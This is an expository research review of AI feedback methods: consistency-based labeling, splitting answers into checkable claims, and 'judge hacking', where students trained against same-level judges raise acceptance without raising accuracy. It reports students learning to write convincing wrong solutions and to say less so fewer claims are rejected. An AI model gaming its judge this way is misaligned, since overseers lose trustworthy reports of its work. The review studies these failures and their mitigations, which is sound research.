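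When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%. The small shortfall from 50% came from differences in length, so the model didn't prefer the truth to a systematic error. Smaller models didn't prefer the truth even when the errors were random. The correct solution did get 55.6% against one false rule of a different kind, and Krestnikov hasn't found out why that rule differed. Popular misconceptions are probably more like the systematic rule than the random errors, because many people repeat them in the same form.

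### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

A labeling can also be coherent because it tracks something other than truth. Wen and colleagues demonstrated the simplest case with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Searching for coherent labels can only bring out concepts the model already has.

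The danger is greater when the model has several suitable concepts and the wrong one is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using methods related to ICM, including the one that reuses a model's predictions. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On math problems, they added a remark that someone agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, presumably because punctuation is less prominent to the model than agreement.

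Combining several methods, or adding correct labels from an easier task, helped in some cases but not reliably. The methods' confidence was also a poor indicator of failure. It was about as high when they labeled political opinions true or false as when they labeled math solutions, even though the opinions had no correct label.

This limits what a few human labels can do. Mahbub and colleagues found that human labels helped more when they covered the questions ICM was least certain about than when they covered arbitrary ones. Labeling those questions is a good way to fill gaps in a concept the model has roughly right. But a model that has labeled all the statements by their political leaning may be certain about every one, in which case its uncertainty won't help people find the mistake. Checking a random sample against known answers would reveal it, but people may not be able to provide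 those answers for the tasks these methods are meant for.

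## Breaking an answer into claims that a weak labeler can check

In most of the experiments on consistency, the model judged one short claim or answer at a time. A typical answer to a user makes many claims, some true and some false. A labeler that gives the whole answer one score has to find the claims, check each one and weigh the mistakes all at once. A weak labeler may lose track and reward a fluent answer over an accurate one. The alternative is to split the answer into atomic claims, each a single factual statement, and have the labeler check them one by one.

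Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAIF-V*, used this approach to train models that describe images. These models often hallucinate, describing things the image doesn't show. Earlier methods for reducing hallucination with AI feedback relied on proprietary models such as GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2023. Yu and colleagues wanted to use feedback from open models instead, including the student itself.

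### From an image to a preference pair

The method works as follows:

1. The student answers the same question about an image several times, with the same prompt and settings. Only the random draws differ.
2. A text model splits each answer into atomic claims and leaves out opinions.
3. The text model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. For example, "The dog is brown" becomes "Is the dog brown?"
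4. The labeler sees the image and one question at a time. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes."
5. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred answer in a pair. Answers with equal counts don't form a pair.
6. The researchers balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, because a short answer has fewer claims for the labeler to reject.
7. The student trains on the pairs with DPO, then writes new answers for the next round.

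If an answer $y$ contains the claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$, its score is

$$S(y) = -\,\#\{\, j : p_{\text{no}}(c_j) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_j) \,\}$$

Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. The labeler stayed the same throughout, so the student couldn't raise its scores by changing the labeler's standards. Checking so many claims made labeling slow. For a student with 12 billion parameters, collecting the labels took 50 hours on eight processors, while training took 8 hours.

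Suppose a photograph shows a woman walking a brown dog past a closed bakery, with a red bicycle leaning against the wall. The student's first answer is "A woman is walking a brown dog. The bakery behind her is open." Its second answer says the same and adds "A man is sitting on a bench, and a red bicycle is leaning against the wall." The labeler might respond like this:

| Claim | Appears in | True? | "Yes" | "No" |
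| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A woman is walking a dog | Both answers | Yes | 97% | 3% |
| The dog is brown | Both answers | Yes | 90% | 10% |
| The bakery is open | Both answers | No | 70% | 30% |
| A man is sitting on a bench | Second answer | No | 15% | 85% |
| A red bicycle is leaning against the wall | Second answer | Yes | 88% | 12% |

The first answer scores 0 and the second −1, so the student learns to prefer the first. This discourages it from inventing the man. But the labeler shares the student's mistake about the bakery, so that mistake affects neither score. The second answer also gets no credit for correctly mentioning the bicycle.

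### Why the answers have to come from the same source

Sampling every answer under the same conditions keeps the style similar, so the main difference left to learn is the content. The 2024 version of *RLAIF-V* tested this on LLaVA 1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After training on pairs of its own answers, the model described nonexistent objects in 10.1% of its responses on a standard test. When the researchers replaced the preferred answers with ones that people had corrected, the rate was 25.7%. The corrected answers were more accurate but differed in style from the model's own, and the researchers suspect that the model learned those superficial differences.

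Training on a full set of human corrections, including the original rejected answers, gave a rate of 28.5%. This result may have a different cause. According to the supplement to *RLAIF-V*, none of the corrected answers came from LLaVA 1.5, and about two-thirds came from two models whose strengths and weaknesses across eight types of question were almost uncorrelated with LLaVA 1.5's. People were therefore correcting mistakes that LLaVA 1.5 may not have made often.

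### Rough checks can produce accurate pairs

The labeler doesn't have to judge every claim correctly. Suppose two answers have ten claims each, with one false claim in the better answer and three in the worse. The labeler rejects 80% of false claims but also 10% of true ones, and its mistakes are independent. On average, it rejects 1.7 claims in the better answer and 3.1 in the worse. The better answer has fewer rejections 75% of the time and more 9% of the time. The method discards the 16% that tie, so about 89% of the remaining pairs have the right label.

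The same arithmetic shows a bias toward short answers. If a third answer has only three claims, one of them false, the labeler rejects 1.0 claims on average. This answer therefore tends to beat the ten-claim answer that also has just one false claim, even though the longer answer makes nine true claims instead of two. Balancing the lengths of the answers counteracts this bias.

People agreed with the labeler's preference in 96.7% of pairs when it checked individual claims and in 66.7% when it scored whole answers. With a smaller labeler that checked claims, agreement was 90.0%. Yu and colleagues also counted it as agreement when people found the two answers equally good, so a labeler that chose at random would score above 50%. If a third of the pairs were such ties, it would score 66.7%, the same as the labeler that scored whole answers.

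These percentages match 29, 20 and 27 out of 30, so the sample may have been very small. If it was 30 pairs, the two claim-checking labelers differ by only two pairs. The gap between checking claims and scoring whole answers is much harder to attribute to chance.

The effect on the student is better evidence. In the 2024 version, LLaVA 1.5 described nonexistent objects in 53.6% of its responses before training. The researchers trained it with three labelers, each of which either scored whole answers or checked claims:

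| Labeler | Whole answers | Individual claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.5, 7 billion parameters (the student itself) | 48.4% | 39.5% |
| OmniLMM, 12 billion | 46.7% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion | 58.4% | 20.6% |

In the table, checking claims worked better than scoring whole answers with every labeler. The largest labeler made the student worse when it scored whole answers but gave the best result when it checked claims, so its knowledge of the images helped only when the task was simple enough. The labeler's ability also mattered, since with claim checking, replacing the student's own labels with the largest model's cut the remaining hallucination rate almost in half.

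### Which result tests an equal labeler?

In one of the two main experiments in *RLAIF-V*, LLaVA-NeXT labels the answers of LLaVA 1.5. The labeler has almost five times as many parameters and hallucinated objects in only 12.6% of its own responses, so the student could learn from a much better model, and the results aren't evidence about feedback from an equal. The 2025 version reports that the student's object hallucination fell by 80.7% and its overall hallucination by 33.7%. In the 2024 version, the student's object hallucination rate ended up at 8.5%, lower than its labeler's, which is impressive for a small model.

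In the other experiment, OmniLMM labeled its own answers, and the share of its responses that mentioned nonexistent objects fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. The 2024 version reports 12.2% and 3.3%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the rate fell by about three-quarters in both. No stronger model looked at the images. A separate small Llama 3 model, trained on examples from a larger one, split the answers, so OmniLMM still had outside help with language. But the splitter never saw the images, so it couldn't correct OmniLMM's descriptions of them.

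The overall error rate fell less than the rate of invented objects. When people checked 146 of OmniLMM's responses for the 2024 version, they found hallucinations in 50.7% before training and 29.5% afterward, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V. GPT-4 also compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4V's, using detailed image descriptions that people had corrected. In the supplement's figures, GPT-4 judged OmniLMM's answers more trustworthy in 58.1% of comparisons but better overall in only 28.3%.

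*MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025), which describes a later open model, uses the same method and extends it to video.

### The mistakes a labeler repeats

A model may reject a claim from its own long description of an image when asked about that claim separately. While writing the description, it can be influenced by its own earlier words and by which things usually appear together, such as a television and a living room. A short question about the television directs it back to the image. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this difference. The student describes an image, answers short questions about its own description, and learns to prefer descriptions with fewer "no" answers.

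They checked by hand how often LLaVA 1.5's short answers were correct, using a sample of 100 questions:

| Type of claim | "No" answers that were correct | "Yes" answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An object is present | 94% | 97% |
| Two objects have a certain relation | 77% | 74% |
| An object has a certain property | 80% | 82% |

The labels are very reliable for invented objects but much less reliable for claims such as which of two pillows is closer. Including relations and properties when ranking the descriptions raised the share with hallucinations from 12.5% to 15.2%. Adding checks can make the feedback worse if the labeler is less reliable at them.

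Training LLaVA 1.5 on its own labels reduced the share of responses with nonexistent objects from 53.6% to 4.7%, lower than the 10.5% that Han and colleagues list for RLAIF-V with the much larger labeler. The larger labeler was better on a more varied set of questions, where the hallucination rate fell from 51.0% to 44.8% with the student's own labels, compared with 32.3% for RLAIF-V. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about relations dropped from 73.9% to 64.5%, although a newer version of the model improved. A student can apparently correct many invented objects by itself, but it needs a better labeler for errors that it can't detect.

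Misreading text and miscounting are examples of such errors. LLaVA 1.5 read the $4 hourly price on a photographed parking meter as $4.20 before training and $7.23 afterward, and it failed to count five oysters both times. OmniLMM showed a similar weakness. Its trustworthiness against GPT-4V rose from 35.5% to 56.6% on test questions about relations but went from 33.9% to 32.1% on questions about text in images. The text result comes from only 28 questions, so it shows a lack of clear progress rather than a decline. Asking about a sign separately doesn't help if the student and the labeler misread it the same way.

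### Leaving things out

The labeler checks only the claims a student makes, not what the answer leaves out, so a student could avoid rejections by describing very little. In the bakery example, "A woman is walking a dog" would score 0, as high as a complete and accurate description.

The method used to turn the labeler's verdicts into a score can strengthen or weaken this incentive. Suppose the labeler rejects 2 of 10 claims in a long answer and 1 of 4 in a short one. Counting rejections favors the short answer, while dividing them by the number of claims favors the long one, which has 20% of its claims rejected rather than 25%. Yu and colleagues tried both methods. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs based on counts and 83.3% of those based on percentages. The trained students had object hallucination rates of 13.3% with counts and 27.1% with percentages. Han and colleagues also got better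 results by counting.

These comparisons don't settle which score produces more useful answers. The object hallucination rate counts a response as bad if it has even one invented object, so saying less improves the result. Han and colleagues therefore tested a stricter rule, under which a preferred answer had to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one. The table shows how many of an image's objects LLaVA 1.5 mentioned, and how many of its descriptions included something false:

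| Training | Objects mentioned | Descriptions with hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| Preferring fewer rejected claims | 50.2% | 10.3% |
| Also requiring at least as many claims | 57.8% | 25.9% |

With the stricter rule, the student mentioned more of what was in the images and still hallucinated less than before training, so the improvement can't be entirely due to caution. However, the reduction in hallucinations was less than half as large as with the looser rule. The stricter rule also removed 53% of the training pairs, so having less data may explain some of that difference. Han and colleagues chose the version with fewer hallucinations, and acknowledge that it can make answers more conservative and less rich.

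### Mistakes in the splitting itself

An answer can be wrong even if every claim extracted from it is true. Suppose an image shows a man in a red coat holding a newspaper and a man in a blue coat holding a dog. The student writes that the man in the red coat is holding the dog. A poor split might produce the claims "There is a man in a red coat" and "A man is holding a dog." The labeler would correctly accept both and miss the error. Splitting can also hide a wrong cause, a wrong order of events or a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises.

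*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes two requirements for a good split. Entailment means the extracted claims must be true if the original text is true. Coverage means they must include everything verifiable in the text. The split in the example satisfies entailment but not coverage, because it leaves out which man is holding the dog.

Making the claims smaller doesn't solve this problem and has no natural stopping point. In the paper's example, a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, but someone could go on to extract "California exists." The paper doesn't use claim size as a measure of quality, partly because earlier studies found that smaller claims don't consistently improve fact-checking. A claim should be small enough to check but still include the relation that might be false.

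### Checking text without seeing the draft

For text, the labeler has no image to consult and can rely only on what it learned in training. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested whether separate questions still help in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Without further training, Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, writes a draft, plans questions about the facts in it, answers them and then revises the draft.

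The main comparison is about what the model sees while it answers the questions. In the joint version, it plans and answers them in one piece of text that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions together without seeing the draft. In the separate version, it answers each question without seeing the draft or the other answers. When asked to list people of a certain profession born in a certain city, the model gave these results:

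| Method | Names that were correct | Correct names per list | Wrong names per list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Separate | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |

On a harder set of lists, 12% of answers were correct in the drafts, 15% with the joint method, 21% with two steps and 22% with separate questions. Most of the advantage over the joint method therefore seems to come from hiding the draft, since a model tends to repeat an earlier mistake that is in its context. RLAIF-V avoids this too, because its labeler never receives the full answer.

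Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only about 17% of the names in the lists were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Naming politicians born in Boston is a different task from recalling where a given politician was born. But the difference in accuracy explains how the model could remove so many of its own mistakes, because it could recall many birthplaces that it didn't use when writing the lists.

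The wording of the questions matters as well. On the harder lists, 22% of Llama 65B's answers were correct after separate open questions and 19% after separate yes-or-no questions. The difference is small and comes from 55 test questions, but it suggests that open questions might improve RLAIF-V, which uses only yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. Asking "What color is the dog?" gives the labeler less of a hint than asking whether the dog is brown.

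The revised answers were also shorter. In biographies, the best version added a step that compared each answer with the draft. It raised the share of facts that a separate fact-checking model could support from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Supported facts therefore fell only from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5. The biographies lost little correct information, whereas the lists lost about a third of their correct names.

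### Training a model on its own fact checks

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) used claim checks to train text models. The student wrote several biographies of the same person, and GPT-3.5 split them into claims and wrote a question for each claim. The student then estimated the probability that each claim was true. The researchers scored each biography by averaging these probabilities and used DPO to train the student to prefer the higher-scoring biographies.

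The researchers did this with the student's untrained judgment and with a version that had first learned to judge answers. To train the judge, they took about 82,000 questions with known answers, had the model answer them several times, and taught it to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts in each biography:

| Student and labeler | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual accuracy score |
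| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B before training | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7% |
| With its untrained judgment | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3% |
| With its trained judgment | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 7B before training | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
| With its untrained judgment | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| With its trained judgment | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

With its untrained judgment, LLaMA-7B mostly learned to write fewer facts. It wrote 19% fewer correct facts and 22% fewer wrong ones, so its accuracy hardly changed. The trained judge did improve the accuracy of both models, but Llama 2 also wrote more wrong facts because its biographies contained more facts overall.

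The result was probably weak mainly because the untrained model couldn't judge many facts. Zhang and colleagues measured how often Llama 2 rated a correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 80% on commonsense questions, but only 53% on medical exam questions and 51% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. After training, the figures were 85%, 60% and 59%. Splitting an answer makes the labeler's task simpler, but it can't supply a medical fact that the labeler never learned. The known answers used to train the judge also came from outside the model, so the better results don't show a model improving on its own.

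*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains the student to do the checking itself. Each training example contains a first answer, a question that tests it, the answer to that question, a second attempt at the original question, and a verdict on whether the answers are consistent. The training can skip selected parts of the example, so the student can learn how to check an answer without learning to imitate every answer it sees. The experiments use short factual questions with reference answers, so this method also depends on outside information. Like other consistency checks, it can miss mistakes that the student makes consistently.

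Giving the labeler search results addresses this problem more directly. *JointCQ* (2025) has a model extract claims and write search queries for them, then has another model compare the claims with the results. The researchers manually checked 50 claims in each of two languages and found that current models did this comparison well. Most of the remaining difficulty was in extracting the claims and writing the queries. Doing these in separate steps with general-purpose models gave clearly worse results than having one trained model do both together. A fairly weak labeler can therefore be enough if it has good evidence and is given the right claims to check.

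## What happens when a model is trained hard against a judge of its own level

People usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers, but a student's answers change during training. If the judge accepts certain kinds of wrong answers, training makes them more common, and the judge makes more mistakes even though it hasn't changed. Judge hacking happens when training raises the judge's acceptance rate without making the student's answers more correct. The student doesn't have to intend to deceive the judge.

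Suppose a student attempts a hard problem eight times and gets it wrong every time. The judge rejects seven attempts but accepts one because its mistake is hard to spot. GRPO then gives the accepted attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Although the judge was right about seven of the eight attempts, the student can only learn from its verdicts to make mistakes that are hard to spot. With an answer key instead of the judge, all eight attempts would get a reward of 0, and the problem would have no effect on the student.

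The danger therefore depends on the student as well as the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which flaw in a judge a student would exploit first by multiplying how often the student already gave answers that exploited the flaw by how often the judge accepted them. The judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of exploitation.

### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

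Let $a$ be the share of the student's answers that are correct. Let $f$ be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy $a$ gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

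The gap can't exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong, because the judge can't accept more wrong answers than the student gives.

Suppose a student is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 27% of all answers, a gap of 7 points over the student's actual accuracy. If training raises the false-positive rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the judge accepts 91% of answers and the gap grows to 71 points. For a student that is right 90% of the time, the same false-positive rate produces a gap of only 4.5 points.

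A judge can have a small gap and still be unreliable, because its two kinds of mistakes can cancel out. If the student is right 80% of the time, a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones has a gap of zero. The ceiling also rises if training makes the student less accurate.

### More convincing but no more accurate

Zhou derived this ceiling and tested how close training could come to it. Qwen3-4B was both the student and the judge. The student answered grade-school math problems in a short format with its reasoning mode turned off, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The judge saw the problem, the student's answer and a brief explanation, but no answer key.

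In each of two rounds, the student wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. Zhou paired answers that the judge accepted with answers it rejected, then used DPO to train the student on these pairs. The final test used 1,319 other problems. Neither the student nor the judge was given the correct answers.

Over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while the student's accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy, about 74 points, was close to the ceiling of 79. Over three more rounds of training, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

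Several checks point to the judge's reward as the cause. Zhou had the original, untrained judge score the student's wrong answers on a smaller set of problems, and its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had changed and not just the judge. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same training method and data, raised accuracy by about 3 points and left the gap almost unchanged. The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter than those that had fooled it before, so the student hadn't simply learned to write more.

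The effect was less consistent in other models. With Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, as both student and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, probably because that judge at first accepted only 13% of the student's wrong answers.

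Judge hacking doesn't require training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. Picking a program the judge rated highly from all 16, instead of taking a single attempt, raised the share that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's ratings and the test results from 20 to 59 points. Fine-tuning a student on the answers its judge rates highest could therefore teach it the judge's mistakes too.

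### When the student can reason

The largest gaps in Zhou's results came from a student that could hardly reason and was usually wrong. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length, it started at 83.6% accuracy on a modified set of math problems, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, where the student was 89% accurate, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

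These results are reassuring about the size of the gap but less so about the judge, which still accepted 54% of the reasoning student's wrong answers after training. Accuracy was also low on the coding problems, where Qwen3-1.7B solved only about 30% with no artificial limit on its reasoning. The gap there was already 27.5 points before any selection or training.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, got a much better result on the same kind of grade-school problems. Their student, Qwen3-4B-Base, could write out its reasoning, and the same model judged each solution without an answer key. The reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked if the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

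One likely reason is that the student could already solve many of these problems and only needed to solve them more reliably, as in sharpening. The judge could then mostly reward correct solutions. But the experiment had no control with random rewards, which have raised the accuracy of other Qwen models, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the judge's verdicts.

The improvement also didn't last. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, and the student's reasoning became formulaic and less and less related to the problem. At 90% accuracy the gap can be at most 10 points, but that limit didn't help here because accuracy itself collapsed. Training a student on its own majority votes can cause a similar collapse, though a judge can reward a bad answer even when the student's other attempts reach different answers.

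A small amount of outside information made a large difference. When the judge had the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The 1% result is surprising because the student could still fool the judge on the other 99%. The logarithm in the reward may help explain this. A 90% chance of "yes" gives a reward of −0.1, but a 0.1% chance gives −6.9, so a judge that has the answer can penalize a wrong solution heavily.

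### Why more judges don't solve the problem

If the student had learned to exploit a weakness of one particular judge, other judges should have noticed. Zhou had several models judge the same student's wrong answers from before and after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
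| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

All the judges accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although Llama's rate rose by only 9 points. The panel accepted about 64% of the correct answers after training, so its approval was a poor indicator of whether an answer was right. The table shows the run in which the panel performed best. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

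On fixed questions, shared errors limit how much a panel can add. Training makes the problem worse by changing which errors the student makes. After training, the whole panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers. In 117 of these cases, none of the three judges had accepted the answer the student gave before training.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why averaging doesn't help with such errors. Suppose judge $j$ gives an answer of quality $q$ the score

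$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is the judge's own. Averaging over more judges makes their individual errors cancel but leaves $c$ as it was. For example, if every judge gives an extra point for a confident tone, the average includes that point too, and a student can earn it by sounding confident.

Comparing the panel's scores doesn't reveal the shared error $c$, because $c$ is the same for every judge and cancels out. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't separate quality from shared error. An answer of quality 7 with a shared error of +1 gets the same scores as an answer of quality 8 with no shared error. Telling them apart takes outside information, such as known answers to some of the questions.

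Two experiments used a panel of judges as the training reward, and both failed. In Zhou's experiment, the student earned its reward only when all three judges accepted its answer. The share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the student and three models from other developers. This made the reward less noisy, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

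### Making the judge answer first

A judge that sees a plausible solution may follow its reasoning and accept its conclusion. Zhou first told the judge to work out the problem itself and to reject the student's answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained student's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the student's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the student's solution throughout. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

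The reason is simple if the judge's answer really doesn't depend on the student's. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only when it happens to make the same mistake, which can't occur more often than it gets the problem wrong:

$$f \le 1 - s$$

Here $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems the student got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems by itself, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. The measured rate was even lower because the judge's wrong answers rarely matched the student's. But the 71.9% rate, when the judge only had instructions to solve the problem, is about ten times that limit, so the student's answer must have influenced the judge's verdict.

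Another three runs used the same idea as a reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the student's answer, and the student earned a reward if the two answers matched. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so this reward prevented judge hacking, but the student's accuracy in math hardly changed.

This success depended on a large difference in ability. The student and the judge were the same model, but the judge solved 93% of the problems and the student, which couldn't reason at length, solved about 20%. Extra computation may explain part of the benefit in the Gemma experiments, where the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or word fragments) and the judge that solved the problems could write 2,048.

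If the student can reason as well as its judge, the protection should be much weaker, because the judge will often get the same problems wrong. A judge that believes Mercury has the shortest day will write down "Mercury" and then accept the student's "Mercury," however independently it works. Suppose the judge can solve only 30% of the problems that the student misses. It could then accept at most 70% of the student's wrong answers. If half of the judge's own wrong answers match the student's, it will accept 35%.

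On the coding problems, committing to its own solution first didn't help a judge that usually couldn't solve the task. The gap fell from 38 to 23 points when Qwen3-8B did this before choosing among the 16 programs, but rose from 59 to 64 points with Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that are easy to match, such as numbers, so it isn't clear how it would work for essays or advice.

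### The judge's quality or its distance from the student?

A judge can be easy to hack because it judges badly or because the student is much more capable than it is. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation, the gap account, reporting that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy." If this is right, even a good judge will eventually fail as students improve, and a mediocre judge might be adequate for a weak student.

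At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult math problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The student started slightly below that and soon passed it, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. The judge's parameters never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the student's solutions changed. The student learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one.

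When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the student learned to hack it sooner. This fits the gap account, but it would also happen if only the judge's quality mattered, since weakening the judge lowered its quality as well as widening the gap between it and the student.

Kenton and colleagues also tried debate, in which a second copy of the student criticizes each solution and earns a reward when the judge rejects it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on true answers, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. A critic no stronger than the student can therefore make a weak judge more useful. But the critic can also hack the judge, and in early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms.

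Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express the gap account as a formula. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees, and give each a rating like those of chess players. If the overseer's rating is $E_o$ and the other model's is $E_m$, the overseer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_m - E_o)/400}}$$

A judge has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance if its own rating is 400 points lower. The ratings measure skill at a particular game, which can rise quickly or slowly with general ability. In a debate game, judges' ratings rose with their general ability while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. More capable debaters were therefore no harder to judge, and the outcome depended on the judge's ability. These games used fixed models, so they don't show what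 happens when a student trains against the judge.

### Testing students and judges in different combinations

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by pairing different students with different judges. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of the grade-school test problems. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They gave a yes-or-no verdict on each solution without seeing an answer key or reasoning first. Wang tested 12 of the 16 possible pairings in 42 training runs with GRPO.

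Before training, Wang measured the judge's quality as the chance that it would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one. To measure the judge's lead over the student, Wang compared this quality with the student's solving accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale. Wang measured judge hacking by the fooled fraction, which is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. If the rate starts at 20% and rises to 60%, it has risen 40 of a possible 80 points, so the fooled fraction is 50%.

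Before most of the runs, Wang chose two pairs of combinations that would put the gap account to the test. In each pair, the judge with the larger lead should be harder to fool if the gap account is right:

| Student and judge | Judge's lead | Judge's quality | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1: 0.5B student, Qwen 3B judge | 2.40 | 84.4% | 26 | 82% |
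| Pair 1: 1.5B student, Qwen 7B judge | 1.49 | 87.3% | 90 | 41% |
| Pair 2: 0.5B student, Qwen 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 74.0% | 19 | 98% |
| Pair 2: 1.5B student, Qwen 3B judge | 0.99 | 80.8% | 37 | 65% |

The opposite happened in both pairs. The judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner than the better judge, and more thoroughly by the end.

Across all 12 combinations, the fooled fraction late in training had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's quality and −0.30 with its lead. The difference between these correlations has a 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.00, so the data can't reliably separate the two explanations. They are hard to separate because Wang calculated the lead by subtracting a fixed number for each student from the judge's quality. Both measures therefore rank the judges in the same order for a given student, and there were only two students.

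Quality did not fully explain the results either. The smaller student eventually fooled judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters to very different degrees: 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo, even though Llama and OLMo had similar quality scores before training.

The most evenly matched pair was the 1.5-billion-parameter student and the Qwen judge of the same size, which could solve 60.5% of the problems. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99%, while the student's accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. Accuracy had briefly risen almost 4 points above its starting level, and no other pair averaged a larger gain at any point in training.

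Small models may not be able to learn much from such a short training run, whatever the reward. Wang therefore repeated the training with true answers as the reward. The larger student gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller student gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judges. But its accuracy fell to 2% with an OLMo judge of 1 billion parameters, and there was no similar drop with true answers.

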